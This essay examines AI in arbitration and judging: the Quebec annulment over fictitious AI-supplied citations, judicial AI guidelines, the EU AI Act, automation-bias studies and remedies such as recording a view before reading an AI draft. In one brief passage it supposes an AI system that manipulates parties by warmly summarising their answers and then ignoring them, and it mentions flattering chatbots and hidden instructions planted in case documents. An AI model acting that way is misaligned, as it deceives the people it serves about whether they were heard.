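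People also give reasons that are not their real ones, like the mock jurors who moved a percentage across a legal threshold and then found a new argument for it. Written reasons are still useful because a reader can check them against the file, for example to see whether the pedestrian said that the indicator was off. If the stated reasons are true and sufficient, they justify the decision against the driver, however the model reached it. But a hidden preference, such as one for parties who write well, could decide many close cases while each decision still looked sound. Only tests across many cases can find such a preference, for example by swapping the parties' labels or details.

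Writing reasons also helps the person who writes them. A Quebec appeal judge observed that people often discover a first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it in writing. An arbitrator who lets a machine write the justification misses that chance to catch a mistake.

### The Quebec award with invented authorities

That observation appears in the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the first publicly reported case in which a court annulled an award because of AI-generated reasoning.

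Osman, a centre that houses adults in care, claimed about C$1.2 million from a Montreal health authority for places it had kept available between 2019 and 2022. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021. Under their agreement, Osman had 90 days to submit a written notice of disagreement, but its association, ARIHQ, did not send one until August 2024. The parties chose an arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, from a list of ten names in the agreement. He heard them for half a day in July 2025 and dismissed the claim on 8 August because the notice was late.

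Osman and ARIHQ argued that the 90-day limit was unlawful because Quebec law forbids contracts from changing the time allowed for suing. Jeanniot rejected this argument in the award, citing an article by a legal scholar, three court decisions and an earlier arbitral award. Nobody could find the article. The three court decisions did not exist, and their reference numbers led to unrelated cases. Quebec's legal information service confirmed that the earlier arbitral award did not exist. A similar reference number led to a real ruling by a labour tribunal, but that ruling concerned a deadline set by statute, not by contract. The award's other citations appeared only in its summary of the parties' arguments, so no real source supported its legal reasoning.

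On 22 April 2026 Justice Martin Sheehan annulled the award and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days. His decision did not depend on whether the award was correct, because a Quebec court cannot review the merits of an award, even one that is "surprising, or even legally tenuous". Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a similar notice requirement in a construction contract, so real authority for Jeanniot's conclusion was available.

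The award failed because the arbitrator had not followed the parties' agreed procedure. They had chosen a particular person to decide and were entitled to that person's own reasoning. The judge added that arbitrators must keep their deliberations confidential and that the public must be able to trust the process. The health authority objected that no expert had shown that Jeanniot used AI. The judge replied that the ordinary standard of proof applied and that, because every authority was fictitious, delegation was the inevitable conclusion.

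The judge accepted that an arbitrator may use research assistants, clerks, translation, help with citations and lawyers' notes, as long as the arbitrator remains responsible for the drafting and nobody else takes control of the reasons. He saw nothing inherently wrong with reliable AI tools. He also said that an award with false references might survive if the use of AI was minimal or concerned a less important point. The invented cases mattered here because they were central, so a party could reasonably believe that checking them would have made the arbitrator reconsider.

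Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* reports that Jeanniot has since given a different account. He said he wrote the award himself from his own assessment of the case, then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities and did not check them. If that is true, the AI tool did not decide the case. The false citations were strong evidence that nobody had checked them, but weaker evidence that an AI tool had reached the conclusion. The annulment is defensible on either account, because an arbitrator who adds authorities after deciding, without reading them, has presented reasons that played no part in the decision.

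### Awards with no visible errors

Suppose another arbitrator pastes both parties' submissions into a language model, asks who should win and signs the result. The model has access to a legal database, so every citation is real and relevant. This arbitrator has delegated far more than Jeanniot says he did. The principle in the Quebec ruling clearly covers this delegation, but the losing party would have almost no way to prove it happened, because the deliberations are confidential, the court will not review the quality of the reasoning, and readers can't tell from a polished award whether the arbitrator or the model wrote it.

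The ruling therefore deters carelessness more than delegation. As tools get better at citing real cases, fewer arbitrators will leave this kind of trace.

*LaPaglia v. Valve* shows how hard such a challenge is when the award contains no fake citations. In 2025 John LaPaglia, who had lost a consumer arbitration against the video game company Valve, asked a federal court in California to set the award aside, alleging that the arbitrator had outsourced the decision to AI. His evidence included an anecdote the arbitrator had told about using ChatGPT for another piece of writing, statements in the award that he said had no basis in the record, and ChatGPT's own opinion that a passage looked machine-written. ChatGPT's opinion is very weak evidence, because language models do not reliably identify who wrote a text. Mayer Brown described the Quebec annulment as the first reported anywhere, which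 implies that LaPaglia had not won on this ground by the spring of 2026.

Courts elsewhere might also treat the Quebec facts differently. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* says the ground for annulment closely resembles one in the New York Convention, the treaty under which most countries enforce foreign awards. But most courts that apply this ground require a serious defect or a link between the defect and the result. Mayer Brown explains that in England the loser would have to show that the arbitrator might well have decided differently. The health authority would have had a fair argument there, because it could point to the real Court of Appeal case.

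If the parties have agreed that AI will make some or all of the decision, they cannot complain that its use broke their agreement. Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator’s use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment* concludes that they would have very little room to seek annulment. A party who agrees to an AI-led process is therefore giving up much of its ability to challenge the award as well as a human decision-maker, and the consent form should make this clear. French law is stricter and allows only a natural person to act as an arbitrator.

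Disclosure is the obvious remedy when arbitrators delegate work to AI without the parties knowing. Before the case starts, the arbitrator should tell the parties which tools they will use and for what. The arbitrator should also keep a dated note of their provisional findings, written before seeing any AI draft. An arbitrator would have to be deliberately dishonest to fake such a note, but even an honest one may sign a draft without much thought when busy.

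### What judges in Quebec may use AI for

Quebec's courts had a similar problem. In March 2026 La Presse reported that a judge's decision cited cases that did not exist, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026). On 4 September the province's four levels of court released joint guidelines, *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*.

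Under the guidelines, judges must not use generative AI to determine the outcome, assess credibility, interpret contested facts or their relevance, or formulate reasons. In the cyclist's case, a judge could not ask a model whether the pedestrian was believable or whether her statement was relevant. The guidelines are presented as recommendations, so it is unclear what would happen to a judge who ignored them.

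The courts permit only narrow uses. A judge may ask for a chronology of facts the judge has already identified, a purely descriptive summary of testimony, or help finding a passage in a particular document. A tool may help report what somebody said, but only the judge may select what is relevant or credible. Judges should not give a tool their draft judgments or case notes. They should also check the parties' documents before giving them to a tool, because the documents may contain hidden instructions to the model.

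Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer, agrees with the core principle of Quebec's judicial AI guidelines but considers them unworkable. He told Canadian Lawyer (*Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do*, 2026) that once a judge has set aside notes, confidential material and unchecked documents, little is left to give the tool. He also thinks that limiting AI to neutral summaries wastes its main strength, which is pointing out inconsistencies.

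In *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, the lawyer Kyla Lee (2026) defends the guidelines as protecting the rule of law. Judicial independence means that nobody else influences the judge, and she finds it strange to give any role in judging to a system whose reasoning is opaque even to its designers.

Shniger is right about inconsistencies. If the driver wrote "I signalled" in one statement and "I think I signalled" in another, a tool that puts the two sentences side by side lets the judge verify the difference in seconds. The judge still decides whether it matters. The guidelines seem to rule this out, because their optional checklist treats assessing the coherence of evidence as off limits. But the courts have good reason to be cautious about letting a tool list inconsistencies, since a list with five in one party's account and none in the other's is in effect an assessment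 of credibility. A sensible compromise would be to allow the comparison if the tool examines both parties' statements in the same way and quotes its sources.

The confidentiality rules are strict partly because no Quebec court yet has an approved, secure AI tool. The courts expect to revise the guidelines as that changes.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act instead regulates the systems themselves. Its list of high-risk uses, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, includes systems intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to a particular case. It also includes systems "used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution", which covers arbitration and probably some mediation.

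The Act's introductory text narrows this somewhat. As the data-protection firm DATUREX reproduces it, dispute resolution tools count as high-risk when the outcome has legal effects for the parties, but purely administrative tools do not. Under the same text, final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". The European Commission gives the example of a system that analyses the facts and submissions and drafts all or part of a judgment. A system like the American Arbitration Association's, which drafts a complete award for a human to sign, would seem to fit that description closely if it were offered in the EU.

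These obligations were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. Developers will then need a risk management system, technical documentation and an assessment of whether the system conforms to the Act. They must also design the system so that a person can oversee it, and the Act specifically mentions that this person should be aware of automation bias. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system was not postponed in the same way and has applied since August 2026, so people in the EU must already be told when their mediator is an AI.

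*Clashing frameworks* (2025) argues for exempting some or all commercial arbitration from the high-risk rules, because the rules fit badly with the parties' freedom to design their own confidential and flexible procedure. The argument is fair for two companies with lawyers but much weaker for consumers, so an exemption should depend on who the parties are.

### Whether human reviewers catch mistakes

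Quebec's judges and the EU's legislators both rely on a human to make the final decision, which protects the parties only if that human notices when the AI is wrong.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified only 20% correctly, and the most experienced 46%.

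Reading a scan is different from reading two conflicting statements, and arbitrators may be more used to questioning what they are told. Judges do depart from software's recommendations. But Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a recommendation of release without money bail for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. A high override rate is therefore not proof of good review, which depends on whether people override the drafts that are wrong.

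Weak human review achieves little. Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 awards and 150 are wrong. Reviewers correct 30% of the wrong awards, which is 45, and mistakenly change 2% of the 850 right ones, which is 17. The parties have paid for 1,000 reviews that reduce the number of wrong awards from 150 to 122, or by less than a fifth.

### Forming a view before seeing the draft

The most promising remedy is for the arbitrator to read the statements and evidence, then record a finding on each disputed fact and a provisional division of fault, before opening the AI's draft. Quebec's optional checklist for judges includes the same step.

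Experiments suggest that delaying an AI system's advice changes how people use it, though not always for the better. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that making people think before seeing the advice, wait for it or ask for it reduced their reliance on bad advice more than explaining the advice did. Participants liked these designs least. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), veterinary radiologists recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI system's. The radiologists agreed with the system less often, whether it was right or wrong, apparently because committing to an answer makes people stick to it.

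If the arbitrator's note and the draft differ, for example on whether the driver signalled, the arbitrator should identify the evidence that explains the difference. The arbitrator may have overlooked the pedestrian's statement, or it may have been counted twice in the draft. An arbitrator who changes their mind should record why. If the disagreement remains and the sum in dispute is large enough to justify the cost, a second person can read the file without seeing either answer.

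Forming an independent view takes nearly as long as deciding the case, which removes much of the saving that made AI attractive. Limiting the review to the disputed findings restores some of it. In the cyclist's case, the parties have confirmed three of the four facts, so the reviewer can spend the time on the signal and the division of fault. A machine can safely do the arithmetic and the chronology. Limited review works only if the parties did confirm the list of agreed facts, because the reviewer would not catch a mistake in that list.

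A service should also measure how well its reviewers catch errors. It can take closed cases with known answers, put a serious error in each draft and mix the drafts in with the reviewers' training work. If reviewers catch only 15 of 50 planted errors, the human check is mostly a formality. The service should never send these drafts to real parties.

### A challenge that can succeed

Even a good reviewer makes mistakes, so the loser needs a way to challenge the decision. Courts offer little help with contested facts in arbitration because the grounds for annulling an award are narrow. In the Quebec case, the judge could annul the award over its procedure but could not have done so merely because the arbitrator believed the wrong witness. A useful right to challenge the facts has to come from the parties' agreement or the service's rules.

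The losing party should be able to contest one finding without reopening the whole case. For example, the driver might say that the pedestrian stood behind a parked van, and attach a photograph. The cyclist should see this and be able to reply. The reviewer should be someone who did not sign the first award. Running the same model again does not count as an appeal, because it would probably repeat any systematic mistake.

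How much the second reviewer should defer depends on the finding. If the first arbitrator decided on documents alone, the reviewer has the same evidence and no reason to defer on whether the driver signalled. If the first arbitrator questioned the witnesses in person, some deference is reasonable. Divisions of fault call for more restraint because, as Lord Reed explained in *Jackson v Murray*, a range of answers can be legitimate. A reviewer who would have put the driver's share at 65% should not change a finding of 70%. But if the state bars recovery above a certain level of fault and the two figures fall on opposite sides of it, the reviewer should explain which side is right.

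While the challenge is pending, the driver can pay the undisputed $2,000 and a neutral body can hold the other $5,000, so the driver doesn't have to recover it from someone who may have spent it.

Many people who lose will not challenge a decision, even when it is wrong. They may lack the time or assume that the machine was right. A service should therefore send a random sample of unchallenged decisions to the reviewers who handle challenges. If they reverse 10% of the sample, the low number of complaints did not show that the decisions were good.

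### Feeling fairly treated and being fairly treated

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia had Americans read about legal proceedings decided by a human or an AI judge. The proceedings also varied in whether the party got a hearing and whether the decision was easy to interpret. Participants generally rated the human proceedings as fairer, but a hearing before the AI judge and a more interpretable decision both narrowed the gap. In some comparisons, participants rated the AI judge as no less fair than the human one.

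The preference for humans came more from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than from doubts about whether the party could have their say. Beliefs about accuracy can be wrong, and they can change. If people learned how models and judges compared on the choice-of-law problem described earlier, they might trust the models more on law, but they would have no reason yet to trust them more on contested facts.

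Trust also depends on the type of case. In *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (2023), Yalcin and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,822 people, who recognised that algorithmic judges would be cheaper and faster but still trusted human judges more. They trusted the algorithm especially little when a case was emotionally complex. In *Algorithms in the Court* (2024), Barysė and Sarel asked people about each stage of a judge's work. Respondents generally considered algorithms fairer for gathering information than for analysing it or choosing the outcome, which is roughly the line the Quebec courts drew. All of this research used imagined cases, and opinions may have changed since, as people have become used to asking chatbots for advice.

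A party's sense of fairness is a poor guide to whether the decision was right. In an experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), students who could give their opinion about a work target rated the procedure as fairer than students who could not, even if they spoke only after the experimenter had set the target and their opinion could no longer change it. An AI system could easily exploit this by asking the cyclist thoughtful questions, summarising her answers warmly and then ignoring them. People in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues made much the same mistake when they called a flattering chatbot "objective".

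Conversely, a driver who did signal, but lost because the only witness missed it, may feel cheated despite a careful hearing and a well-reasoned award. On the facts, that driver is right. No procedure can prevent every such result when the evidence is poor. All the arbitrator can do is be honest about how close the case was.

Parties' feelings about the process still matter in their own right. People who think a process was fair are more likely to pay without enforcement, and listening to them respectfully takes little effort. But a service should measure these feelings separately from the accuracy of its awards, because satisfaction scores alone don't show that its decisions are good. Surveys can show whether parties felt heard, preferably with winners and losers counted separately, since winners tend to give higher ratings. To check accuracy, the service needs evidence that turned up later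 and reviewers who never saw the draft.
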